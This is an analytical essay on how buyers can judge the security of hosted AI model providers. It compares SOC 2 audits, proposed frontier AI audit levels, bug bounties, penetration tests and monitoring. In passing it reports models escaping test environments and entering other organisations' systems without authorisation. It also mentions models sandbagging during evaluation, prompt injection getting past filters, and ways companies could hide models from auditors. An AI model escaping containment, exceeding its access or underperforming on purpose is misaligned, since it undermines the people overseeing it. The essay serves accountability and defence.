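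These measures should discourage the worst work, but they take effect after the audit, and a customer can't tell from a report whether a reviewer would have approved of it. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises customers to judge the scope, the rigour of the testing and the findings for themselves. The advice is right, although KPMG sells audits and benefits if customers distrust the cheaper ones. A customer can follow some of it in minutes by checking whether the auditor is licensed and enrolled in peer review.

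### Good procedures around a flawed product

An honest and thorough auditor could still pass a company whose servers send one customer's files to another. Exa's change controls require that someone other than the author review each code change, that automated tests run, and that only authorised staff deploy the change. If a model company with the same controls added file storage, an engineer could forget to make the code check that a file belongs to the customer requesting it. The reviewer could miss the omission, and the tests could pass because nobody wrote one for that case. The auditor would find no exception, because every required step was carried out and recorded.

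The audit gives the insurer good reason to believe that somebody reviewed the code, but much less reason to believe that the code is correct. The auditor isn't at fault for this, having been asked about the procedures. Code review still catches many mistakes, and a company that skips it will presumably ship more.

Audits are more directly useful against neglect. When an auditor asks for quarterly access reviews, the company has a reason to hold them, and a review can reveal that a contractor who left in March still has a login. The benefit is greatest at a small company that had no such routine before a customer demanded a report.

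It is harder to show that audited companies suffer fewer breaches. Companies that buy audits tend to be larger and to have more money for security, so they might do better even if the audits achieved nothing, but they also hold more data that thieves want. Differences in detection also distort the comparison. Suppose that a group of 100 audited companies and a group of 100 unaudited ones each suffer ten breaches, but the audited group has better logs and notices eight of its breaches, while the other group notices four. A researcher who counted known breaches would conclude that audits double the risk. A fair study would follow the same companies before and after their first audit and need some way to find the breaches that nobody reported.

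Individual cases show only that audited companies get breached too. Anthropic lists a SOC 2 Type II report, yet Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's internal business systems through suppliers' software. The Mixpanel breach of November 2025 falls within the period covered by OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report. The breach is consistent with the report, because OpenAI's own controls may all have worked. OpenAI's customers can check the report to see whether OpenAI mentions the breach in its description and how the auditor tested OpenAI's reviews of suppliers that year.

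## What would an audit of a whole AI developer add, and who requires one?

An insurer can learn from a model company's SOC 2 report whether managers approved code changes and whether former staff lost their logins, but not whether the model's safeguards work, whether a determined thief could copy the weights, or whether the company uses its own models safely.

Developers' internal use of AI models has already led to security incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases, all reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed that models got out of their test environments. A SOC 2 audit could easily miss such incidents, because a company may leave its test environments outside the audited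 system, as METR did.

### Checking the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes an audit in which an outside team would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers developers of closed general-purpose models that are no more than a year behind the best. It leaves out companies that only host other people's models, so their customers would learn nothing new about the hosts' servers.

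The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks; unintended harm by a system, such as permanently deleting critical files; theft of or tampering with weights, research or customers' data; and harm that develops through people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. SOC 2 audits mostly concern theft and tampering.

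Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole because a correct finding about one part of it can mislead. Auditors may establish that the model behind the insurer's API refuses dangerous biology questions, but the company may run another version with weaker safeguards for its own researchers. An engineer may loosen a filter a week after the test. The model may refuse a request in a chat but carry it out in small steps as an agent. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no filter. Cathedral's break-in was somewhat similar. By Anthropic's account, the agents failed against its own software and got in through its suppliers' business tools.

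The auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Training a large model occupies many chips for weeks, so records of chip use can reveal a model that the company never mentioned.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would probably get more work if the idea were widely adopted. These co-authors also know better than most people how little evaluators are currently allowed to see.

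### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When they expected it to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
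| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and that it isn't running an unprotected model anywhere else.

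At **AAL-1**, auditors can query several versions of one system through its API, read the model's written reasoning, and switch the safety classifiers on and off. They also get an organisation chart, a few internal documents and some interviews. They can ask the model their own biology questions with and without the safeguards, which should expose a safeguard that barely works. But they accept most of the company's statements without checking them, including that there is no other model.

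The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion is more reassuring the harder the auditors looked. If a skilled tester would need 400 hours on average to find a way past the safeguards, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, one tester working 120 hours over three weeks has about a 26% chance of finding it (1 − e^(−120/400)).

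At **AAL-2**, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get "gray-box" access, which lets them see some of the system's inner workings, along with samples of training logs, records of past incidents and the company's full safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check whether the model is deliberately underperforming. They also compare its statistical signature with that of the deployed model to confirm that customers are using the version the auditors tested.

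An AAL-2 audit could therefore confirm that the company's biology tests gave the results it published and that managers followed the release rules. It would probably reveal whether the company had published only its favourable results. But it depends on the samples being representative and on nobody actively deceiving the auditors, so they could miss a carefully hidden model.

At AAL-3, the auditors may examine any system, process or decision, over several years. They have white-box access to every model, including its weights, and can read internal messages about safety and security. They look for a hidden model by tracking what the company's chips were doing, a method called compute accounting.

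The records have to be very complete for this to work. If a company has 100,000 chips and its records explain 94% of their time over 90 days, the unexplained 6% is equivalent to 6,000 chips running for the whole period. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, those chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a large model. AAL-3 auditors would have to find out what the chips had been doing, and they would still be assuming that the monitoring equipment reported accurately.

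**AAL-4** drops that assumption and treats the company as well funded and trying to deceive its auditors. Several audit teams, independent of one another, make unannounced inspections, check logs that the company can't secretly alter, and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. Employees can earn rewards for revealing undeclared computing. Brundage and colleagues borrow much of this from arms control and suggest that it might one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. It would be far too expensive to use just to reassure an insurer about its policyholders' letters.

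The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and recommends that the most advanced developers reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. In January, its authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Auditors at those two levels have to show that they have seen everything that matters, which is hard because an employee can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry weights out on a USB stick.

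The conclusions would also expire sooner than those of a SOC 2 audit, whose logo a company may display for a year. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. If the company changed something that a conclusion depended on, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody had rechecked the conclusion. This would suit companies that update their models every few weeks better, but they would have to tell the auditors about changes promptly.

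### What outside evaluators do now

Most outside evaluation falls well short of AAL-2. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only an ordinary user's access and tested a model once, under a confidential contract. Few examined how the company made decisions. Some developers mentioned outside evaluators in their published safety reports without naming them.

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. In some of this work they could read a model's reasoning or internal documents. These tests can protect even customers who never see the results, but they cover only particular models and don't show how the company stores its weights or what else it runs.

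Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The report assessed the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage. METR therefore had to judge Anthropic's argument about its own models, which is closer to auditing than running a standard set of test questions would be.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic had begun working with some by November. An embedded evaluator can see how staff behave when a deadline is close, which a visiting team can't, and may notice a model that isn't mentioned in any document. But besides access, an audit needs stated criteria and a conclusion that outsiders can read, and an evaluator who shares an office with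 the staff for a year may find it harder to publish an unflattering conclusion.

### Keeping the secrets safe

Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk, because anyone who wants a developer's secrets can attack its auditors instead. METR's SOC 2 report didn't test whether METR's controls worked over time. That may be enough for an organisation that mostly queries models through an API, but a developer should want considerably more assurance before it hands over unredacted safety cases, let alone weights.

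Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors, and that only a few of them see the most sensitive material. Merger lawyers and penetration testers already work under similar conditions. Auditors could also run their tests inside secure hardware that hides the model from them and their questions from the company. OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

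Companies can also use these precautions as an excuse to refuse access. If a company refuses without a good reason, the paper recommends that auditors draw the unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. That seems right, provided somebody independent can decide what counts as a good reason.

A remaining difficulty is that rivals would share auditors. An auditor who has spent three months inside one laboratory will remember what she learned there when she starts at the next. Even if her contract forbids her to repeat it, that knowledge could still influence which questions she asks.

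### The White House accord

The nearest thing the United States has to an industry-wide audit requirement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise that President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Trump called the accord morally binding, Mascellino reports, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

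webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended). An internal team makes sure that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same thing, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

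According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed that each will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls in place and will aim to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

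The auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and until then they would have to judge the controls against whatever the company already intended. If a board committee meets on 31 January, an auditor hired on the last permitted day will have had 31 days, which is enough for a short AAL-1 review but far too little for AAL-2.

The accord also leaves much to each company's discretion. It sets no level of assurance, so a brief review by an accounting firm and a year of embedded evaluation might both satisfy it. The controls it describes concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems they shouldn't, but its examples don't include theft of weights or leaks of customer data. Its signatories expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence. However, the reports go to the board, and the announced commitments include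 no duty to publish them, so an insurer may learn only that the company has an auditor.

Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the accord. An insurer that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock could benefit from an audit of Anthropic's model, but the accord adds no new check on the servers that handle the insurer's letters.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary is a little unfair to the external auditors, who could turn out to be strict, although each company chooses its own auditor.

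### Who is qualified, and who pays them?

Six companies promised to hire auditors by the same date, but few people are qualified to do the work. An audit team needs experts in AI evaluation, security and governance, and sometimes biology. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer and still own its shares.

The small number of customers is also a problem. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Even an audit firm that served all six signatories would exceed both limits if it had no other clients, because it would get 16.7% of its fees from each if they paid equally. It would need other kinds of clients or a looser rule.

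Brundage and colleagues would let experts who own shares contribute to an audit if they disclose their holdings, but not lead one. They propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and further qualifications in specialities such as biosecurity. They also want to train academics, who already have many of the necessary technical skills. Accreditation would help customers distinguish experienced evaluators from new firms, but it would have little effect by 31 December because training people takes time.

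The usual objection to company-paid audits applies here too, perhaps more strongly than to SOC 2. An AI auditor depends on the developer for access as well as money, and could lose both by writing a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend heavily on a few large clients. They would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3. They wanted progress on new ways of paying by the end of 2026, which is also the accord's deadline for each company to hire its own auditor.

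Developers could pay for audits in other ways, such as through a common fund. A public body could then assign the auditors, much as a court can appoint an expert whom neither side chose. Developers would no longer be able to seek out a lenient firm, but they would also have less say over whom they let in, which matters when auditors can inspect the model's weights.

### State and European rules

Laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish and report information rather than undergo outside audits. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must also disclose how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but doesn't assign anyone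 to inspect developers for them.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an audit. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified outsiders carry out evaluations in addition to their own. Exceptions include models similar to one the company has already shown to be safe, and cases where the company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception makes sense given the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it also gives companies a reason not to search very hard.

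| | Is it binding? | Must an outsider check? | What must the company publish or report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Yes, an auditor or evaluator the company picks | Nothing publicly; auditors report to a board committee |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No | Framework to the public; incidents to the state |
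| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Yes, for many model evaluations | Framework, model reports and serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |

Brundage and colleagues judge that both state laws cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partly, and emotional dependence and similar harms not at all. They judge that the European code covers the first three fully and the last partly. These ratings measure the scope of the rules, not their enforcement, so a law can be rated as covering a risk even if nobody tests the company's defences against it.

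Under most of these rules, the company also largely sets its own standard. If a developer's framework promises "appropriate" protection for its weights, even an honest auditor can do little more than confirm that some protection exists. A company can pass a SOC 2 audit with vague controls for the same reason. Stricter criteria can be too rigid. If auditors always ask the same 500 biology questions, developers will learn to pass those, and a checklist that takes two years to revise will describe models that are no longer in use.

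Brundage and colleagues would avoid both problems by fixing the goals of an audit and letting auditors choose and change their methods. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could set standards, withdraw accreditation and have a second team repeat an audit to check the result. The repeat audits are probably the most valuable part, because a lazy auditor can complete the required paperwork without looking closely, but would have trouble explaining why a second team with the same access took only a week to find an unguarded model that it had missed.

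### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objections

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the audits would be independent, that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and that the government could block training or releases.

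David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes rules to suit itself. In October, he had warned that a bill he attributed to Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

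Sacks has a good point about the threshold. The 6,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10²⁵ operations in about seven weeks, and a well-funded start-up could rent that many. An audit also costs smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. A $1 million AAL-2 audit is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion a year, and 10% for one that earns $10 million.

This is a reason to set a better threshold more than a reason to reject audits. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by how close a model's performance is to the current best, so a start-up several years behind would stay outside however many operations it used. California adds a revenue test, which reserves the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Either rule would spare most start-ups. Under the first, a small company that matched the leaders would still face a large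 bill, but the case for auditing it is strong because weights stolen from a small company are just as dangerous.

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without any official deciding what it may release. But customers can't sue over a failure they don't know about, and many of the failures that matter here are invisible to them. Audits would help by creating records of what the company knew. They also don't require anyone to approve releases, since a model can stay on sale after an auditor publishes a damning report. Sacks's objection therefore applies much more to Amodei's proposed power to block releases than to Amodei's proposed audits.

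Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook for legislation to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may still resist.

Buyers can require an audit without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require one, at a stated level and by an accredited auditor, before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. A large insurer could put a similar condition in its contract and ask for a public summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. A small insurer probably couldn't get a leading developer to agree, but it could read the summary that a larger customer had obtained.

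## How much does each mechanism catch that the others miss?

A large insurer may see a model company's audit report, a summary of its penetration test and some figures from its bug bounty. To use them together, the insurer needs to know which failures each method could have found. The company also has continuous monitoring, in which software checks settings and records activity, and staff follow up the alerts.

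### Seven failures and four ways to find them

The table rates each method by the systems it covers, the access it gives and when it takes place. The ratings are judgements, and a method with a well-written contract or a generous bounty can do better than its rating.

| Failure | Bug bounty | Penetration test | Annual audit | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code flaw in the API | Good: any customer can look for it | Good, but only for that week's code | Poor: auditors check the procedure, not the code | Poor until someone exploits it |
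| Storage open to the internet | Good: strangers scan for it all the time | Good if the server is on the agreed list | Poor: a small sample, months old | Good if the software covers that server |
| Weak supplier | Poor: usually out of scope | Poor without the supplier's permission | Fair: auditors check how the company reviews suppliers | Fair: may catch an intruder coming in |
| Former employee's login still works | Poor: outsiders can't see staff accounts | Fair: testers with inside access may find it | Good: auditors compare leavers with accounts | Good if it covers every system |
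| Prompt injection in an agent | Good where the company accepts it | Fair: only if the contract includes it | Poor: auditors rarely try the attack | Fair: may catch an odd action |
| Stolen weights | Poor: researchers have to stop early | Fair: testers can try the route | Fair: auditors check who has access | Fair: may catch a large transfer |
| Ignored reports | Poor: the company closes them itself | Poor: testers don't read the queue | Fair if the company has set a deadline | Fair: software can flag overdue reports |

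The missing ownership check on stored files suits a bounty because anyone with two accounts can look for it at any time. Hired testers with the source code would probably find it sooner, but if an engineer introduces the flaw the week after the testers leave, it may stay there until the next test. Auditors would only confirm that somebody reviewed the change. Monitoring does little at first, because a thief's requests use a valid key and look normal until the thief has fetched thousands of files. Users' complaints revealed the 2023 ChatGPT leak.

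Open storage is easier for everyone to find. Wiz, for example, found DeepSeek's database within minutes. Software that checks cloud accounts for public storage could find it even faster, if every account is connected to the software.

All three mechanisms cover suppliers poorly, worse than anything else. Mixpanel discovered its own breach, and Cathedral found the flaws in Anthropic's business software, which Anthropic says its bounty didn't cover. An auditor can usefully check whether the company reads its suppliers' audit reports, but those reports have the same weaknesses as the company's own.

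The break-in through OpenAI's forum is a harder test of the table because it combined a supplier's flaw with one of OpenAI's. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), a first-hand account, confirms the $6,500 reward and the repair in about 14 hours, and dates the attack to 25 July 2026. The three, who work at the security firm Hacktron, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for flaws in an image decoder that OpenAI's public forum relied on, and took control of the forum, which the company Discourse hosts. A fault in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into OpenAI's private code repository, where they proposed a harmless change as proof.

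OpenAI's bounty explicitly excluded tests on the forum, and OpenAI said it was paying only for the fault on its own side. That fault was in scope, so the bounty deserves some credit. But a researcher who obeyed the rules would have had trouble showing how serious the fault was, because the attack started from the forum, which she wasn't allowed to test.

Outsiders help least with failures that only staff can see. A contractor's forgotten login looks like any other account from outside, but an auditor with a list of people who have left can find it in minutes. None of the best-documented incidents began this way, so this row of the table is based only on reasoning.

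Theft of model weights is harder for every mechanism to catch. A bounty hunter who reaches the storage system has to stop before copying anything, so she can't show whether anyone would have noticed. The nearest published case is the 2024 extraction of a model's last layer through the API, which researchers found and a yearly audit probably wouldn't have. Monitoring has an advantage when someone steals the whole model, because the file is so large. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, though a thief inside the building could avoid the network by copying the file to a portable drive.

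An outside firm found EchoLeak, an attack that got past Microsoft's own filters, which supports the high rating for outsiders on prompt injection. That rating drops to zero at a company that refuses reports of prompt injection. Monitoring can still help, for instance by holding email that an agent tries to send to an address the company has never used.

The disclosure process can't be expected to catch an ignored report, because that is a failure of the process itself. The researcher can publish the findings, as Wiz did after DeepSeek didn't reply, but may lose legal protection by doing so.

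### Do outsiders find different flaws?

The table is based on the assumption that the methods complement one another, and the best evidence for this comes from web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 25,000 security reports about Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome, and about 6,000 about Firefox. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. The flaws outsiders reported differed significantly in type from those internal teams found, and both differed from the flaws attackers exploited.

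Outsiders find different kinds of flaws from internal teams, which is a good argument for having a bounty. But the kinds they find also differ from those attackers use, which suggests that companies pay for some flaws that nobody would have used. Atefi and colleagues want bounties to reward the kinds that attackers favour.

Outsiders also tend to find flaws late. In Chromium, 1,297 outside reporters found flaws in versions in wide use, while 198 found them in versions still in development. A company that hosts its own model can't rely on outsiders to find flaws before launch unless it gives some of them early access.

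Even if outsiders and the internal team find different types of flaw, the team might eventually have found the outsiders' flaws itself. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) leaves this question open for the most valuable flaws, even though the programme it studied attracted top researchers. The choice of method also matters within a single team. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared several detection techniques on one Java application and concluded that using only a few of them would miss flaws that the others find. Systematic manual testing covered more of the standard categories of web flaw than the other techniques did.

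A company can use its own records to estimate how many flaws exist, including those nobody has found, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose hired testers and bounty hunters examine the same API. The testers find 12 flaws, the hunters find 20, and 4 are on both lists. The testers therefore found a fifth of the flaws the hunters found. If they also found a fifth of all the flaws, there are 60, and the two groups together have found 28. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

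### How long does a flaw stay undetected?

A simple model shows how much timing matters. Suppose a flaw appears at a random moment, an audit takes place every *T* months, and each audit catches the flaw with probability *p*. The wait for the first audit averages *T*/2. The number of audits that miss the flaw before one catches it averages (1 − *p*)/*p*, and each miss adds *T* months:

average time = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*

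A yearly audit that catches a flaw half the time takes an average of 18 months to find it, with 6 months until the first audit and 12 more because audits can miss it. Even a perfect yearly audit would take 6 months on average.

Outside researchers search all the time. If they find the flaw at a constant rate *h* of 0.1 a month, they take an average of 1/*h*, or 10 months, to find it.

To combine the two, we can calculate the chance that auditors find the flaw before outsiders do. The first audit may come at any point in the next 12 months, and the average chance that outsiders still haven't found the flaw by then is (1 − e^(−1.2))/1.2, or 0.582. The auditors catch half of these flaws, so the first audit contributes 0.291. The next audit can find the flaw first only if this one misses it (0.5) and outsiders miss it for another year (e^(−1.2), or 0.301), so each audit contributes 0.151 times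 as much as the one before. Over all audits, the chance that auditors find the flaw first is 0.291/(1 − 0.151) = 0.343.

The auditors therefore find the flaw first 34% of the time and the outsiders 66%. While the flaw is undetected, outsiders find it at a rate of 0.1 a month, so their 0.657 chance of being first equals 0.1 times the average number of months it goes undetected. That average is about 6.6 months.

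Scope changes these results considerably. The table's last column adds a thief who finds the flaw at a rate of 0.02 a month, a fifth of the researchers' rate.

| Where the flaw is | Average time until auditors or researchers find it | Chance that the thief finds it first |
|---|---|---|
| In both scopes | 6.6 months | 12% |
| In the bounty's scope only | 10 months | 17% |
| In the audit's scope only | 18 months | 27% |
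| In neither | No limit | Certain eventually; 21% within a year |

The flaws Cathedral used in Anthropic's business software were close to the case in the last row, since neither the bounty nor the yearly audit was likely to lead anyone to them.

### Are the numbers realistic?

A rate of 0.1 a month is high by historical standards. In the browser study, at least one other person rediscovered about 9% of the flaws in versions already in wide use, and patches took 74 to 81 days on average. If all the rediscoveries happened before the patches, the rate was 0.03 or 0.04 a month. For open-source software, GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical time before disclosure at 218 weeks, but warned that this was probably too long. That is about 50 months, which implies a rate of 0.02 a month.

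With *h* at 0.02, outsiders alone would take 50 months to find the flaw, and adding the yearly audit would cut this to about 13. Audits are therefore more useful for a product that few researchers look at, such as a small host's, provided the auditors can find the flaw.

That condition is often false for a SOC 2 audit, which mostly checks procedures. If *p* is 0.05 rather than 0.5, the average for yearly audits rises from 18 months to 234 months (19.5 years). The 50% figure is more plausible for a good penetration test, or for a routine failure such as a login that nobody removed.

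AI tools are speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, notes that the usual 90-day disclosure period is based on the assumption that discoveries are scarce. If AI doubled the speed of both researchers and thieves, the thief's chance of finding a flaw first would stay at 17% if only the bounty covered it, but would rise from 27% to 42% if only the audit covered it, because the auditors would still come once a year.

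The most doubtful assumption is that the methods find flaws independently, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with *h* at 0.19 and *p* at 0.9, and half are hard, with *h* at 0.01 and *p* at 0.1. The averages of *h* and *p* don't change, but the average time with both methods rises from 6.6 months to 28. Nearly all of that time comes from the hard flaws, which take 53 months on average, so a company that finds most of its flaws quickly can still have a few very old ones.

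The model also measures time only until someone finds the flaw, although customers remain exposed until the company repairs it. The EchoLeak repair took another five months. If the company wrongly rejects a quarter of valid reports, the outsiders' useful discovery rate falls to 0.075 a month and their average wait rises from 10 months to 13. Researchers also lose interest as a programme ages. The model counts all flaws equally, whether they expose one file or every file.

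### What one check can learn from another

Auditors can use bounty records for more than checking whether the company replied on time. Brundage and colleagues list vulnerability disclosures and users' bug reports among the evidence an auditor of a frontier developer could ask for. They also want the lead auditor to see the results of others' security tests, so that there are no gaps between those tests and the audit.

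Auditors can use repeated vulnerability reports to decide where to look. Suppose 1% of a company's code changes skipped the required security review. A random sample of 25 changes has only a 22% chance of including one that did. Suppose also that bounty hunters keep reporting missing ownership checks in the file storage code, where 10% of changes skipped the review. If the auditor takes all 25 changes from that code, the chance rises to 93%. That sample doesn't represent the whole company, so a careful auditor would take it in addition to the random one.

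Audit findings can also guide bounty hunters and penetration testers. If an auditor notices that the company left an old test environment out of the audit, the company can invite bounty hunters to attack it. If the auditor finds that the company removes departing employees' access late, the next penetration testers can start with a former employee's login and see how far they get.

A company can also use every valid report to test its monitoring, because it knows when the researcher made her requests and can check whether they triggered an alert. If only 3 of the last 20 successful attacks triggered one, a real thief would probably have gone unnoticed too. The company should also check which rule triggered each alert. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers to add their HackerOne names to their requests, and a rule that looks for those names would never catch a thief.

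### Too many audits, or too few insiders?

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that efforts to hold AI companies accountable had relied heavily on periodic audits and lacked a structured way for users to report problems after release. It gives the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on automated hiring tools as examples. It proposes extending coordinated disclosure from security vulnerabilities to any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits.

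Cattell and colleagues' case is strong for behaviour that depends on how people use a model. An auditor might confirm that a hiring model treats several groups fairly, and users might later find it biased against a group the auditor never examined. They say the auditor should widen the tests for future models. They would also keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them on later versions, because a problem can return after retraining. The same practice would suit planted emails that have hijacked an agent.

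One argument for audits is that outsiders can't see most of what matters inside a company. Brundage and colleagues accept that tests of public products are valuable, but consider them insufficient because public information rarely gives enough detail. However many users test a product, they couldn't discover that the company runs a second model without safeguards, or that 40 people can copy the weights when only 5 need to. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that users of a hosted model often can't tell which version they are using, or reproduce a problem after the company has changed the model. An auditor could ask for the old version and the logs.

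Each criticism is right about a different failure. Brundage and colleagues accept much of the criticism about timing, since they want automatic checks between the deeper reviews.

Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel that can hear an appeal when a company rejects a report, and can look at the company's confidential data. More audits or more reports would not settle who decides these disputes. A panel would have helped the researcher whose model replies seemed to contain strangers' insurance letters, because it could have compared the first letter with the company's records. But it would need the power to demand those records, and a company that would rather close the report has little reason to grant that power voluntarily.

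### Testers on contract

Companies can catch some of what public bounties and yearly audits miss by hiring people to attack their systems all year. In March 2025 OpenAI described such an arrangement with the security firm SpecterOps, which simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems.

By the formula for audits, a monthly test that catches a flaw 10% of the time takes 9.5 months on average to find it, about half as long as a yearly audit that catches it 50% of the time. Contracted testers also get paid when they find nothing, so they can check dull places that a bounty hunter would skip. The company can also let them go further, for example by letting them copy a dummy file the same size as the weights to see whether anyone stops them.

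In November 2026, OpenAI brought in two more firms, both of which had already broken into an AI company. On 2 November it announced that researchers from Cathedral would join its own teams in an internal "security sprint". Four days later it announced that Hacktron would help test whether its systems are secure when they interact with outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron had exploited a weakness in those interactions in July, so a bounty report seems to have redirected OpenAI's contracted testing.

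Hiring these firms was sensible, but it may leave researchers unsure whether out-of-scope testing is acceptable. Hacktron attacked a forum that OpenAI's bounty excluded, and Anthropic says Cathedral also went out of scope. OpenAI then hired both firms, while a student who tested out of scope might receive a legal threat.

Contracted testing also misses flaws. Hacktron found a way in 16 months after OpenAI announced its work with SpecterOps, perhaps because that contract, too, excluded a forum on another company's servers. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's engineers already use to search for flaws, so the two groups may miss the same ones. Customers also see little of the results. OpenAI's announcements describe the work but not how many serious flaws the testers found.

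### What a buyer should ask

An insurer that is about to send policyholders' letters to a hosted model can ask the company serving the model about each failure. A refusal to answer is not always a bad sign, since some answers would help an attacker, but the company should be able to explain what it can't share and who has checked it.

| Failure | Question | An answer that should worry the insurer |
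|---|---|---|
| Code flaw in the API | Did your penetration testers have two customer accounts and the source code, and what have you changed since? | "The test found no critical issues", with nothing about access |
| Storage open to the internet | Which of your cloud accounts does your automatic checking not cover? | "None", from a company that has no list of its accounts |
| Weak supplier | Which suppliers hold our staff's names, our prompts or our files, and may researchers test them? | A list that includes the cloud provider and nobody else |
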